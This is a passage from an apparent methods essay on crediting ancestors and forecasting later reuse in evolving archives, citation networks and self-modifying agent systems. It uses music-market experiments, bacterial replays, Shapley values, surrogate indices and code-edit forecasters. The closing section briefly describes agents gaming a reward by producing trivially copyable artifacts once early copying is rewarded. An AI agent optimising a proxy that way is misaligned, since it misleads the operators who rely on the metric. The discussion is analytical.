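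This method also provides its own threshold for significance. A rule that makes no difference should be as likely to gain a point as to lose one, so the most negative score in a run shows roughly how far luck can move a score in either direction. The lowest score stayed above −30 in each of 20 runs, so Channon treated a rule as significant once its score reached 30. The method probably undercounts very common rules, because they have so many copies that they often survive 1,000 steps of random selection and then gain no points.

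Some researchers try to avoid using a shadow. *Flow-Lenia* (2025) describes a simulated world in which patterns of matter move and compete. One of its measures sums each pattern type's mass over all time steps, so a large pattern that never changes scores high. To avoid this, *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) counts only growth. If pᵢ(t) is type i's share of all mass at time t, the type's score increases by (pᵢ(t) − pᵢ(t − 1))² whenever its share rises, and stays the same otherwise.

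The paper describes this as filtering out neutral drift, but it removes only part of the drift, because random fluctuations include rises as well as falls. In the neutral population of 100, a type with a half share would gain about 0.00125 per generation from luck. A steady rise of one percentage point per generation would add only 0.0001 per generation, so luck would contribute more to the measure than a slow but real success. An analyst who uses this measure still needs a shadow for comparison.

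### Exposure and the music market

An artifact can do better than chance, as measured against a neutral shadow, without being any good, because displayed or high-scoring artifacts get chosen more often and each choice can bring further attention. Huizinga and colleagues made this point about Picbreeder's front page, but the site had only one history, so nobody could see how its favourites would have done with a different front page.

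Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) solved this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by creating several histories at once. They built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to any song, rate it and then download it. The site randomly assigned each participant to an independent group or to one of eight "worlds". The independent group saw only the names of bands and songs. Participants in a world also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

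They ran the experiment twice, with about 700 participants in each world and 1,400 in each independent group. The listening and inequality figures below come from Salganik and Watts's fuller account, *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (2009). The Gini coefficient measures how unequally downloads were divided among the songs, from 0 (equal shares) to 1.

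| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement of songs in the eight worlds | Random places in a grid | One column, most downloaded first |
| Chance of listening to the most popular song | About 20% | Almost 50% |
| Chance of listening to a song of middling popularity | About 7% | About 5% |
| Gini coefficient across the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds than in the independent group. Results also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group, even though the worlds had the same songs and the same kind of participants. Sorting the songs by popularity increased the differences between worlds by about 50%, but this increase narrowly missed statistical significance.

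Quality still affected a song's success. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by a song's popularity in the independent group. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Yet when Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank over the eight worlds, the averages from the two experiments correlated at 0.93. The songs therefore had a fairly stable order of appeal, but a single world was a poor guide to it, and most open-ended systems are run only once.

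Popularity can correct itself over time. In a later experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the download counts, so that the least popular songs appeared the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became partly real, but the very best songs eventually recovered. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* suggests that this can happen when enough people ignore the crowd and choose what is best, because their choices gradually make the better option more popular. How long this takes depends on how many people try unpopular options, and many systems give them few chances to do so.

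### Correcting for exposure

The simplest correction is to divide successes by opportunities. In the second experiment, about 40% of listens led to a download. Suppose two songs have this rate, but one is at the top of the list and the other is in the middle. Among 700 visitors, about 350 would hear the first and 35 the second, giving 140 downloads and 14. Dividing by listens gives 0.4 for both. On a site like Picbreeder, the equivalent measure is branches per display. In a program that picks parents by score, it is improvements per child.

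Rates are imprecise when they are based on few displays. If the site displayed an image three times and one user branched it, the rate is 33%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 91%. Dividing by opportunities may also not remove all of the crowd's influence. In the second experiment, 40.1% of listens led to a download when participants could see the counts, compared with 37.7% when they could not. Participants may have downloaded songs because others had, or the counts may merely have led them to better songs.

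Randomising what people see is more reliable. A site could reserve a tenth of its display slots for images chosen at random and estimate appeal only from the branches that start there. This works better for groups of images than for single ones, because an 80% chance of detecting the difference between branching rates of 1% and 2% requires about 2,300 random displays for each of the two being compared. The site could manage that for all low-rated images together, but hardly for each of several thousand.

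### Hitchhikers and substitutes

Biologists call it hitchhiking when a useless feature spreads because it is in the same organism as a useful one. If a coding agent gains a better search tool and a pointless change to its log format in the same edit, every descendant may inherit both. The two changes then have equally many descendants, and both would count as successful when compared with a shadow run, because both last longer than they would under random selection.

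A simple precaution is to count only the inherited features that a descendant uses. In Geb, Channon ignored genetic rules that played no part in an agent's development, which were the vast majority of the rules in long genotypes. For software, the system can log which inherited functions a child runs. But a function can run every time without helping, so a stronger test is to remove it and measure the loss, as Lenski and colleagues did with the mutation before EQU. It also helps if offspring have several parents, because useful and useless features then end up in different descendants, which an analyst can compare.

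A whole artifact can also hitchhike. Suppose a user copies image A, changes one shade of grey and publishes the result as image B, and everyone then branches from B. B has a large clade, but without B people would have branched from A and lost nothing.

B is also an example of replaceability. Useful artifacts can be replaceable too, because the same solutions often arise more than once. *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* gives the example of the flagellar motor, the rotating machinery that propels many microbes, which evolved independently in bacteria and archaea. The second motor could have appeared without the first. An ancestor can therefore be useful, and present in every successful lineage of a run, and still contribute little by the formula above.

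Replaceability changes with time. An early artifact may have no substitute when it appears but a dozen within a year. Losing it might delay a success without preventing it, so the analyst has to either set a deadline before comparing the probability of success with and without the artifact, or compare the time until success.

### Shuffling parents

The easiest test uses only the log. The analyst keeps every artifact's creation time, reassigns its parent at random from the artifacts that existed then, and measures the size of the clade of the artifact in question. Repeating this a thousand times shows how often chance produces a clade as large as the real one. The analyst can also account for exposure by drawing parents in proportion to how often the site displayed them, instead of uniformly.

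Searching the whole archive for remarkable clades requires a stricter test, because among 1,000 artifacts with no merit, about 30 will have a clade that chance would produce only 3% of the time. The analyst should therefore compare the most remarkable artifact in the real archive with the most remarkable one in each shuffle. An artifact that passes this test could still be a hitchhiker or have a substitute, because shuffling the family tree doesn't show what people would have made without that artifact.

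### Removing one ancestor and rerunning

To learn what would have happened without an ancestor, an analyst can restore the system to the moment the ancestor appeared, delete the ancestor and run the system again. This test removes a single artifact, whereas the POET test switched off all transfer. The analyst then compares the result with reruns that start from the same moment and have the same budget but keep the ancestor. The comparison should leave out the original run, because its success is the reason the analyst chose that ancestor.

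Chen and colleagues distinguish rerunning the full process from retesting one finished system with different random seeds. Only rerunning the process shows whether it succeeds repeatedly. Twenty tests of one final agent give a precise score for that agent, but they are evidence from a single run of the process.

Suppose that 12 of 20 reruns succeed with the ancestor and 9 of 20 succeed without it. Success has fallen from 60% to 45%, which sounds substantial. The standard error of the difference is

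√(0.60 × 0.40/20 + 0.45 × 0.55/20) ≈ 0.156

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −16 to +46 percentage points, so the reruns are compatible with the ancestor being responsible for most of the successes, and also with it making success less likely. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.53. If the ancestor made no difference and 21 of the 40 reruns succeeded, a gap of at least three successes in either direction would occur by chance about half the time. With 12 successes in the comparison group, the number without the ancestor would have to fall to four for the result to pass the usual 5% threshold.

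If the true rates were 60% and 45%, the analyst would need about 170 reruns in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One run of the Huxley-Gödel Machine took 517 processor-hours, so 340 full reruns would take about 176,000 processor-hours, or 20 years on a single processor. Restarting partway through takes less computation, and final scores usually carry more information than a count of successes and failures. Still, a removal test with 20 reruns can identify only ancestors with very large effects.

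### Replaying from saved points

A replay extends the removal test to a whole lineage. The analyst restarts the system many times from each of several saved points and plots the chance of success against the starting point. A sharp rise between two points shows that something important happened between them, even if nothing visible changed. A replay takes more computation than a removal test because every point needs its own set of reruns, and the system must have saved its complete state at each point.

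The name comes from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who imagined replaying the tape of life and predicted that every replay would turn out radically different, according to *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*. Researchers can do a small version of this with bacteria, because they can freeze them and revive them later.

The best-known case comes from Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with twelve populations of *E. coli*, which live in a liquid containing glucose and a larger supply of citrate. These bacteria normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present. After 15 years, cells in one population evolved this ability, but no other population had done so after 30 years (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*).

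The change might have needed one extraordinarily rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time, or an ordinary mutation in a population that earlier changes had prepared for it. Blount, Borland and Lenski tested these explanations in *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation* (2008) by restarting evolution from frozen samples of different ages. If a single rare mutation were enough, old and recent samples should have been equally likely to produce the change.

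Blount, Borland and Lenski found no citrate-using bacteria among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, nor among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples evolved the ability significantly more often, which points to some preparatory change by generation 20,000, more than 10,000 generations before citrate use appeared. The bacteria that carried this change could not live on citrate, so a test of that ability would have given them the same score as their ancestors. Citrate use still evolved rarely, in only four of the 72 populations in the first set of replays.

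These results apply to the conditions of the experiment. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute the common view that the case demonstrates historical contingency. Their team had earlier obtained 46 separate citrate-using mutants under conditions that directly favoured the ability, some within as few as 12 generations. How easily an ancestor can be replaced may therefore depend on what the conditions reward.

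Replays can also suggest that a lineage died out through bad luck rather than inferiority. After the citrate users appeared, bacteria that could not use citrate lived alongside them for more than 10,000 generations and then died out. To test whether the citrate users had become too strong for them, Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, restarted the population 20 times from a sample taken shortly before the extinction and 20 times from an older one. The bacteria that could not use citrate survived in every replay, and they could even reinvade the population that had replaced them. Turner and colleagues concluded that a rare accident in the experimental conditions had probably wiped them out. Their lack of descendants was therefore poor evidence that they were inferior.

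Replays are easier in digital evolution, where a program can save every state exactly. Ferguson and Ofria (2023), in *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, replayed lineages of Avida programs that had evolved to learn from cues, first from widely spaced points and then step by step around the places where the chance of success had risen. Sometimes a single mutation accounted for a large part of the rise. Starting with wide spacing saves a lot of computing. On a lineage of 111 steps, repeatedly halving the interval locates one sharp jump in about seven rounds. If the chance rises gradually, or rises and falls, halving can identify the wrong step, particularly when each estimate is based on only 20 reruns.

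### Splitting credit among joint ancestors

Removing one ancestor at a time can mislead when several contributed together. Suppose the chance of success is 20% with neither ancestor A nor ancestor B, and 60% with both. The table shows three ways this could happen. The removal effect is the drop in the chance of success, in percentage points, when the analyst deletes one ancestor and keeps the other.

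| Relationship between A and B | Chance with only one of them | Removal effect of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 60% | 0 | 20 |
| Each helps separately | 40% | 20 | 20 |
| Both are necessary | 20% | 40 | 20 |

In the first row neither ancestor seems to matter, although together they add 40 points. In the last row the removal effects add up to 80 points, twice what the two ancestors contribute together. The removal effects sum to the joint contribution only when each ancestor helps independently of the other. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* makes a related point about mutations: if their effects on fitness are completely independent, later mutations do not depend on earlier ones, and history makes no meaningful difference.

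The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the gains of a coalition, always adds up correctly. The analyst adds the ancestors one by one in every possible order, notes how much each raises the chance of success when its turn comes, and averages over the orders. For n ancestors, with v(S) as the chance of success when only the set S is available, the value of ancestor i is

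φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)], summed over all sets S that leave out i

In the first row of the table, A adds 40 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its average contribution, the Shapley value, is 20. In the last row it adds nothing if it comes first and 40 points if it comes second, so its value is again 20. The Shapley value is a fair division, but it doesn't show whether the two ancestors were substitutes or partners. Someone deciding what to keep in an archive needs to know this, because losing one ancestor does no harm if the two were substitutes but loses the whole gain if they were partners. It is therefore better to report the removal effects next to the Shapley values.

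The number of reruns needed rises quickly with the number of ancestors. Ten ancestors have 1,024 possible subsets, so at 170 reruns per subset the exact calculation would take about 174,000 reruns. Sampling a thousand of the orders at random, with one rerun at each of the 11 stages from no ancestors to all ten, would take 11,000 reruns and estimate each share to within about six percentage points.

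The method suits ancestors on separate branches, such as the parents of a robot or the sources an agent read before an edit. It fits a single line of descent poorly, because a grandchild could not have arisen without the child, so only one order is possible. The natural way to divide the credit in that case is to run one replay from just before each ancestor and another from just after it, and to credit the ancestor with the increase in the chance of success.

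## Correcting for age and forecasting later use

Counts of descendants and transfers favour old artifacts, because there has been more time to build on them. If nobody has used an artifact that appeared last week, it may be useless or just new. Statisticians call such a count *censored*, meaning that it is only a lower bound on the final count. Censoring is a particular problem for someone monitoring a running system, because the newest artifacts would be the first to show a change of direction.

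A hypothetical archive shows how large the effect can be. It gains 200 artifacts a month, and the system eventually reuses 25% of them. Of those reused artifacts, 20% are first reused by the end of month 1, 50% by month 3, 80% by month 6 and all by month 12. These cumulative shares make up the *delay curve*. Suppose the system doesn't change, and an analyst counts the reused artifacts today.

| Age of the artifacts | Reused so far, out of 200 | Share |
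|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 50 | 25% |
| 6 months | 40 | 20% |
| 3 months | 25 | 12.5% |
| 1 month | 10 | 5% |

The last column falls by four fifths in under a year when plotted by date of creation, although the new artifacts are as good as the old ones. Citation databases contain the same artificial decline. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) counted the papers from each year that had at least one citation. The number dropped sharply towards the end of their data because the latest papers had had less time to be cited.

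### Comparing cohorts at the same age

A *cohort* is all the artifacts made in the same period. The simplest correction is to compare cohorts at the same age, for example by comparing this spring's count after three months with last spring's count after three months. This requires a date on every link, but no forecast.

The analyst estimates how many artifacts in a young cohort the system will eventually reuse by dividing the number reused so far by the delay curve's value at the cohort's age. Suppose that 18 of the 200 artifacts in a three-month-old cohort, or 9%, have been reused. Only half of all first reuses happen by month 3, so about 36 artifacts, or 18%, should eventually be reused. The analyst then compares this 18%, rather than the current 9%, with the usual 25%.

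The estimate is still below 25%, but it is based on only 18 reused artifacts. The standard error of the observed 9% is √(0.09 × 0.91/200), or about two percentage points, so the 95% range at three months is about 5% to 13%. Doubling both ends gives 10% to 26% for the eventual share, which includes the old norm of 25%. If the true share were still 25%, a cohort of this size would have 18 or fewer reused artifacts at three months about 8% of the time. The analyst therefore has only weak evidence of a decline. If the count reached 29 by month 6, the range would narrow to between 12% and 24%, which just excludes the norm, but the analyst would have to wait three more months.

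The same numbers can be used to forecast whether a single artifact will be reused. A new artifact has a 25% chance of eventual reuse. If it is still unused after three months, the chance is 0.125/0.875, or 14%, and after six months it is 6%. Pruning unused artifacts from an archive at three months would therefore discard quite a few that the system would have used later.

The analyst has to estimate the delay curve from cohorts at least twelve months old, recording how long each reused artifact waited for its first reuse. A three-month-old cohort contains no delay longer than three months, so 40% of its first reuses fall in month 1, compared with 20% in a complete cohort. Pooling younger cohorts directly with older ones makes reuse look faster than it is, and the analyst then gives up on young artifacts too early.

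The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool in medical statistics, avoids this by using each cohort only for the ages it has reached. For each age interval, the analyst finds the fraction of artifacts unused at the start that are still unused at the end. Multiplying the fractions for all intervals up to a given age gives the share still unused at that age. In the invented archive, 95% stay unused through month 1 and 92.1% of those stay unused through month 3, so 87.5% are unused at three months.

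The curve is also an estimate. If it came from one old cohort with 50 reused artifacts, its 50% value at month 3 would have a standard error of seven points, which would widen the range for the young cohort to roughly 9% to 27%.

### When the delay curve changes

All of this assumes that new artifacts take as long to be reused as old ones did. Suppose that reuse has slowed, so that only 36% of first reuses now happen by month 3. The same 18 artifacts would then imply that 50 will eventually be reused, which matches the old norm of 25%. If reuse has sped up and 75% of first reuses happen by month 3, they would imply a total of 24, or 12%. We can't tell from a single count whether the system will reuse fewer artifacts or just as many, but later.

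As a partial check, the analyst can compare the young cohort's growth with that of the old cohorts, where the count at month 3 was two and a half times the count at month 1. With counts of about 7 and 18, only a very different ratio would be a warning. The analyst can also record the forecast of 29 reused artifacts at month 6 and later compare it with the actual count.

Changes in how much a system produces can distort even comparisons between artifacts of the same age, because each new artifact is another opportunity for older ones to be reused. If a system suddenly produces more, its existing artifacts will be reused more often without being any better. For example, a rise in the number of new papers can increase citations to older ones.

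Suppose every new paper lists the same number of references, spread over the same range of ages. The citations an average one-year-old paper receives are then proportional to the number of papers appearing now divided by the number that appeared a year ago. If volume doubles every two years, this ratio stays at about 1.41, so steady growth does not distort comparisons between papers that reach the same age at different times. A change in the growth rate would, because if volume then stayed level for a year, the ratio would fall to 1 and the average one-year-old paper would receive 29% fewer citations without being any worse.

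Dividing by the ratio corrects only for volume. If a preprint server capped submissions per person, the cap would mainly affect people who submit a lot, so cohorts from before and after it might also contain different kinds of paper. An open-ended system has the same problem when its operators change how many artifacts each agent may add.

### Papers that waited for decades

Every delay in the invented archive ends within twelve months, but delays in science have no such limit. Researchers call a paper a *sleeping beauty* if it attracts little attention for years and then suddenly becomes popular. Earlier studies had found few of them, but they used arbitrary thresholds for how long a paper had to remain obscure and how many citations it then needed.

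Ke and colleagues replaced the thresholds with a continuous score. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, then measure how far the real history lies below that line. With cₜ as the citations in year t, ℓₜ as the height of the line and tₘ as the best year, the score is

B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ)/max(1, cₜ), summed over all years t from 0 to tₘ

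A paper that climbs steadily from 0 citations to 20 in its tenth year scores 0. One that has none for ten years and then receives 20 scores 90. The most extreme of 22 million papers scored 11,600. These are some of the top 15:

| Authors | Subject | Published | Citations took off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | The basis of principal component analysis | 1901 | 2002 |
| Freundlich | Adsorption in solutions | 1906 | 2002 |
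| Wilson | A range of plausible values for a proportion | 1927 | 1999 |
| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen | Whether quantum mechanics is complete | 1935 | 1994 |
| Hummers and Offeman | How to make graphitic oxide | 1958 | 2007 |

Most papers have low scores, but Ke and colleagues found no gap between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. As a kind of neutral model, they also reshuffled the citations among physics papers while keeping their order in time. The highest score in the reshuffled data was 30, whereas one real physics paper from 1951 scored 1,722, so chance and the growth of the literature can't explain the longest delays.

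Many of these papers succeeded late because another field took them up. For about 80% of the 1,000 top-scoring papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. Zachary's 1977 paper about a social network had little impact for about 30 years, then became popular after an influential paper in network science used its data to test a method for finding communities. This is transfer in the sense used for POET, and it makes the delay hard to forecast because the delay depends on when someone in another field has a use for the data.

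However, a paper may be cited long after its technique came into use. Statisticians relied on principal component analysis long before 2002, and Fisher's exact test, another technique whose original paper scores highly, was in textbooks for decades. Some of the "awakenings" probably reflect a change in whether people credit the original paper. In an archive that logs copying links automatically, late credit would not be mistaken for late use. (For the three-month-old cohort above, Wilson's method gives 12% to 28%, and it is more reliable than the simple formula when counts are small.)

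*Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) summarises earlier work by van Raan, who found that a neglected paper's probability of awakening after a deep sleep falls as a power law of the time asleep. The probability falls steeply at first and then ever more slowly, so an old unused paper has a small chance of being used, but never zero. No archive is old enough to show the whole curve, so it is safer to forecast reuse within a fixed period, such as twelve months, than reuse at any time.

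### Forecasting citations from the first few years

The delay curve treats all the artifacts in a cohort alike. A more ambitious approach fits a separate curve to each one. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, assumed that three things determine how fast a paper gains citations: how many it already has, how far its novelty has faded, and a "fitness" that stands for how the research community responds to it. From these they derived the total c(t) after time t:

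c(t) = m(e^(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1)

Here Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which rises from 0 to 1, and m is the average length of a reference list, which they set to 30. The other three numbers differ between papers: λ is relative fitness, μ determines how soon citations come, and σ determines how long they keep coming. As t grows, Φ approaches 1, so the lifetime total is 30(e^λ − 1), which depends only on λ. A λ of 1 gives about 52 citations and a λ of 2 about 192.

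They fitted the curve to the first five years of citations for physics papers from the 1960s and computed a range for each paper's total 30 years after publication. The real total lay within the range for 93.5% of the papers. The ranges appear to extend about two standard deviations either way, so they should contain about 95% of outcomes if the uncertainty estimates are sound. The result shows that the ranges had about the right width, but it doesn't show that they were narrow. Three older growth models did far worse, with more than half of the papers ending more than two standard deviations above the forecast.

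Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014) repeated the analysis in *Comment on "Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact"*. For 14.75% of papers, the fit produced enormous errors and unreasonably large values, including a λ above 10. Under the model's formula, a λ of 10 implies a lifetime total of about 660,000 citations. Overall, they found the forecasts less accurate than simply using a paper's short-term citations as the estimate of its long-term ones. *Response to Comment on "Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact"* (2014) attributed the errors to overfitting, in which a flexible curve follows the noise in a few early data points. Standard methods that penalise extreme values prevent this, and the response reports that the model beats the simple approach with or without these methods.

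A later test by other researchers suggests that both sides were partly right. Reia and Fontanari (2021), in *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, followed 4,669 physics papers for 50 years and gave the models ten years of data instead of five. They sorted the papers into four classes by the shape of their citation histories. For the class whose citations came earliest, which made up 36% of the sample, the best forecast was that a paper would receive no more citations. For the other three classes, the 2013 model did significantly better than that forecast.

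It did worst on the class whose citations came latest, with an average error of about 40%. A forecaster would most like to find these 374 papers, because each had about a 60% chance of being among the 10% most cited. After two years, they had about as many citations as the rest. Reia and Fontanari conclude that early counts give no useful information about the papers that end up highly cited. That seems too strong, since by year ten this class already had the highest median count. Their sample also leaves out true sleeping beauties, because every paper in it had at least ten citations in its first five years.

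Since errors are this large, a forecast should include a range. *Predicting the long-term citation impact of recent publications* (2015) describes how to produce one with quantile regression, which estimates several points of the distribution of future citations instead of a single value. The method uses only two inputs, the journal's impact factor and the number of early citations.

### Forecasting from the shape of a family tree

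A count of citations or descendants doesn't show where they are in the tree. Two artifacts with ten descendants each may have different prospects if one gained them in a recent burst and the other gained them slowly.

In *Predicting evolution from the shape of genealogical trees*, Neher, Russell and Shraiman (2014) used this idea to forecast which influenza viruses would be the ancestors of the next winter's viruses. A fit virus leaves many offspring, so its part of the tree should branch rapidly. Their *local branching index* adds up the lengths of all the branches around a virus, in every direction, after multiplying each small piece by e^(−x/τ), where x is its distance from the virus. A branch of length τ that starts at the virus adds 0.63τ to the index, while the same branch starting at a distance of 2τ adds 0.09τ. Unlike the clade estimate in the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the index also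 counts ancestors and cousins, so it can rank a virus that has no descendants yet.

For each year from 1995 to 2013, they built a tree from viruses collected between May and February, picked the virus with the highest index and measured its genetic distance to the viruses of the following winter. The choice was informative in 16 of the 19 years and nearly the best possible in about 30% of them. On average, the method did as well as a model designed for influenza and trained on earlier years. It did poorly in several years when a few mutations with large effects changed how the immune system recognised the virus. The method assumes that fitness changes in many small steps, so that a lineage doing well now will probably continue to do so.

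Neher and three other researchers later tested that assumption in *Limited Predictability of Amino Acid Substitutions in Seasonal Influenza Viruses* (Barrat-Charlaix, Huddleston and colleagues, 2021). In the same type of influenza, they looked at 120 new mutations that had each risen from nothing to about 30% of the virus population. The mutations' average share then stayed flat, whereas most should have kept rising if they had been spreading because they were useful. A mutation's chance of taking over the population was about equal to its current share, as expected from luck alone, and a high branching index made almost no difference.

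The index still picked viruses close to the next winter's. Barrat-Charlaix and colleagues say this is because it tends to favour typical viruses, which are closer to any future population than viruses are on average. A consensus sequence, built from the most common letter at each position, did just as well without any information about growth.

An analyst who forecasts from branching in an archive should compare the forecasts with those of two simple rules, one that predicts each clade will keep its current share and one that picks the most typical artifact. Closeness to the future population is a poor test for a stepping stone, because a stepping stone may look nothing like the artifacts that descend from it.

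### Replacing a late outcome with early measurements

A *surrogate* is an early measurement used in place of a later outcome. Doctors, for example, use tumour size in place of survival. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which covers how technology companies use surrogates, calls the simplest kind an "autosurrogate". This is an early effect on a metric, which an analyst may multiply by a conversion factor to estimate the later effect on the same metric. Doubling the three-month count above applies the same idea to a cohort.

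Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements instead. The method needs old data that contain both the early measurements and the late outcome, and an experiment that contains only the early measurements. The analyst uses the old data to fit a model that predicts the late outcome Y from the early measurements S and background facts X. The prediction E[Y | S, X] is the surrogate index. The analyst then computes the index for every case in the experiment and compares its average with and without the change under test.

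Suppose a system tries a new rule for choosing parents on a random half of its archive. In old cohorts, each extra child in the first month predicted 0.8 more descendants after a year, and each extra point on a test predicted 2 more. The new rule produces 0.5 more children in the first month but lowers test scores by 0.3 points. The estimated effect is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 2, or −0.2 descendants, so the rule probably reduces later use slightly even though it increases early use.

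The estimate equals the true long-term effect under three conditions:

- *Unconfoundedness*: the cases with and without the change are otherwise comparable, once the analyst adjusts for X. Random assignment ensures this.
- *Surrogacy*: once the analyst knows S and X, knowing whether a case received the change adds nothing to the forecast of Y. The change must not affect the outcome by a route that the early measurements miss.
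- *Comparability*: the early measurements predict the outcome in the same way in the old data and in the experiment.

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job training programme in California that had nine years of follow-up. They hid the later results from one site, Riverside, and used three other sites to learn how early employment predicts later employment. Six quarters of data gave an estimate close to Riverside's nine-year effect, with standard errors 35% smaller. The estimate is more precise because the index leaves out the variation in outcomes that the early measurements don't explain. This was a favourable test of comparability, because all four sites belonged to the same programme in the same state.

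Companies have tested the index on shorter delays. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) used experiments at Netflix, with the result after two months as the late outcome. If Netflix had adopted every change with a significantly positive index, 79% of the adopted changes would also have been significantly positive after two months. It would have adopted 65% of all the changes that were significantly positive by then, and would need to run about 53% more two-week tests to make up for those it missed. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports that after the first month, estimates from an index were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. A policy that simply maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo.

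The index can also get the direction of an effect wrong. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks to predict purchases. People who click on informative advertisements are more likely to buy, but clickbait raises clicks without making anyone want the product, so that relationship no longer holds. Adding a second measurement, such as time spent on the seller's website, reduces the error because clickbait doesn't raise both.

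Hidden causes are another problem, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) addresses. If keen users both click more and stay longer, clicks will predict how long users stay in the old data, even if getting them to click more doesn't make them stay. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that the index then overestimates long-term effects. A change can even raise early engagement but make more people leave eventually, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

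Athey and colleagues prove that no one can tell from the two datasets alone whether the conditions hold. They recommend building a library of early measurements that have matched late outcomes in many past cases. The operator of an open-ended system could build such a library from the system's old cohorts.

### Likes and remixes on Artbreeder

The obvious early measure of a picture is how much people like it. In *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026) compared likes with later use on Artbreeder, a website where people modify and combine pictures with generative AI. Each day, the site posts a seed image for a "remix party". Users remix any picture in the party, keeping some aspect of the original, and enter their favourite results for others to remix. The data contain 130,882 images from 368 parties.

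They measured an image's novelty by how improbable it was under a statistical model of the site's pictures. They trained the model on half of the parties and applied it to the other half. They measured complexity by the number of segments that an image-recognition program found in the image. The table converts their estimates into percentages and shows what an increase of one standard deviation in each feature predicts, with the other features held constant.

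| Feature | Likes | Later remixes |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +4% | −1% |
| Complexity | no clear effect | −7% |
| Distance from its parents | −1% | +4% |
| Lateness of entry | −21% | −35% |
| Number of participants in the party | −21% | +8% |

Users like novel images slightly more but remix them slightly less, so a ranking by likes would favour somewhat different images from a ranking by later use. Youngblood and colleagues suggest that people prefer simple material to work with, much as musicians sample plain drum breaks. However, these opposing effects of novelty are tiny, and the instruction to keep some aspect of the original may have put people off remixing unusual images.

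Lateness has by far the largest effect on remixes. A party attracts attention for a limited time, so late entries probably have less chance of a remix whatever they look like, which is another case of censoring. If an analyst left lateness out, anything that became more common towards the end of a party would seem to discourage reuse. Images did become simpler and more alike as parties went on.

The full model explained 43% of the variation in likes but only 9% in remixes. Some of the 43% presumably comes from party size and lateness, not from the pictures. Even with tens of thousands of images, the measured features of a picture are very weak predictors of whether anyone will build on it.

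### Forecasting the effect of an agent's next edit

With self-modifying agents, a forecaster can also read the code of a proposed change before it is tested. In *Predict Before You Modify*, Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026) added such a forecaster to Zhang and colleagues' hyperagents system. When an agent drafts a change, a language model reads the draft, the parent's results and the archive, and estimates the probability of each possible outcome on each task. On a coding task, for instance, the new agent might solve it, submit a patch that fails, submit nothing or never finish. If the predicted total score is below the parent's, the agent receives the forecast and may revise its draft once. The system tests the final draft whatever the forecast.

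Every five generations, an agent rewrites the forecaster's code and instructions based on past forecasting errors. The new version replaces the old one only if it forecasts the next five changes better. Those changes happen after the rewrite, so the new version can't succeed by memorising old results.

On coding tasks, the new version had the lower error in 19 of 28 comparisons. If each version were equally likely to win, the new one would win at least 19 about 4% of the time. On a fixed set of early changes in four domains, the last version's error was 8.7% to 24.4% lower than the first version's. The forecaster did worse when Xie and colleagues hid the proposed code from it, so it was not merely repeating the parent's score.

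It is less clear how much the forecasts improved the agents. In the original system, new agents solved a median of 17% of a preliminary set of coding tasks. Asking agents to reconsider every draft without a forecast raised this to 29.25%, and using forecasts selectively raised it to 29.5%. Agents that revised every draft with a forecast reached 36.5%, which suggests that forecasts help. But each method had only five runs, and on the paper's main measure of progress, the 95% intervals for the differences between the revision methods all include zero.

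Forecasting the next test score is also different from forecasting later use. An accurate forecast of the next score would have prompted a revision of the harmful mutation that led to EQU in Avida, and it would have given no sign that POET's stumbling walker would return to flat ground with a better gait. Xie and colleagues propose extending their method to sequences of changes whose early steps bring little immediate gain but make larger improvements possible later. Until someone does this, a system that revises every draft forecast to score poorly may remove some of its own stepping stones.

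### When the system optimises the surrogate

Once a system selects artifacts by an early measurement, that measurement tends to become less informative. Suppose that in old cohorts, 20% of artifacts gained a child in their first month. Of these, 30% led to a success within a year, compared with 5% of the others, so the overall rate was 10%. The operators then reward agents for artifacts that gain a child quickly. The agents respond by making artifacts that are trivial to copy and alter, and the share with an early child rises from 20% to 60%.

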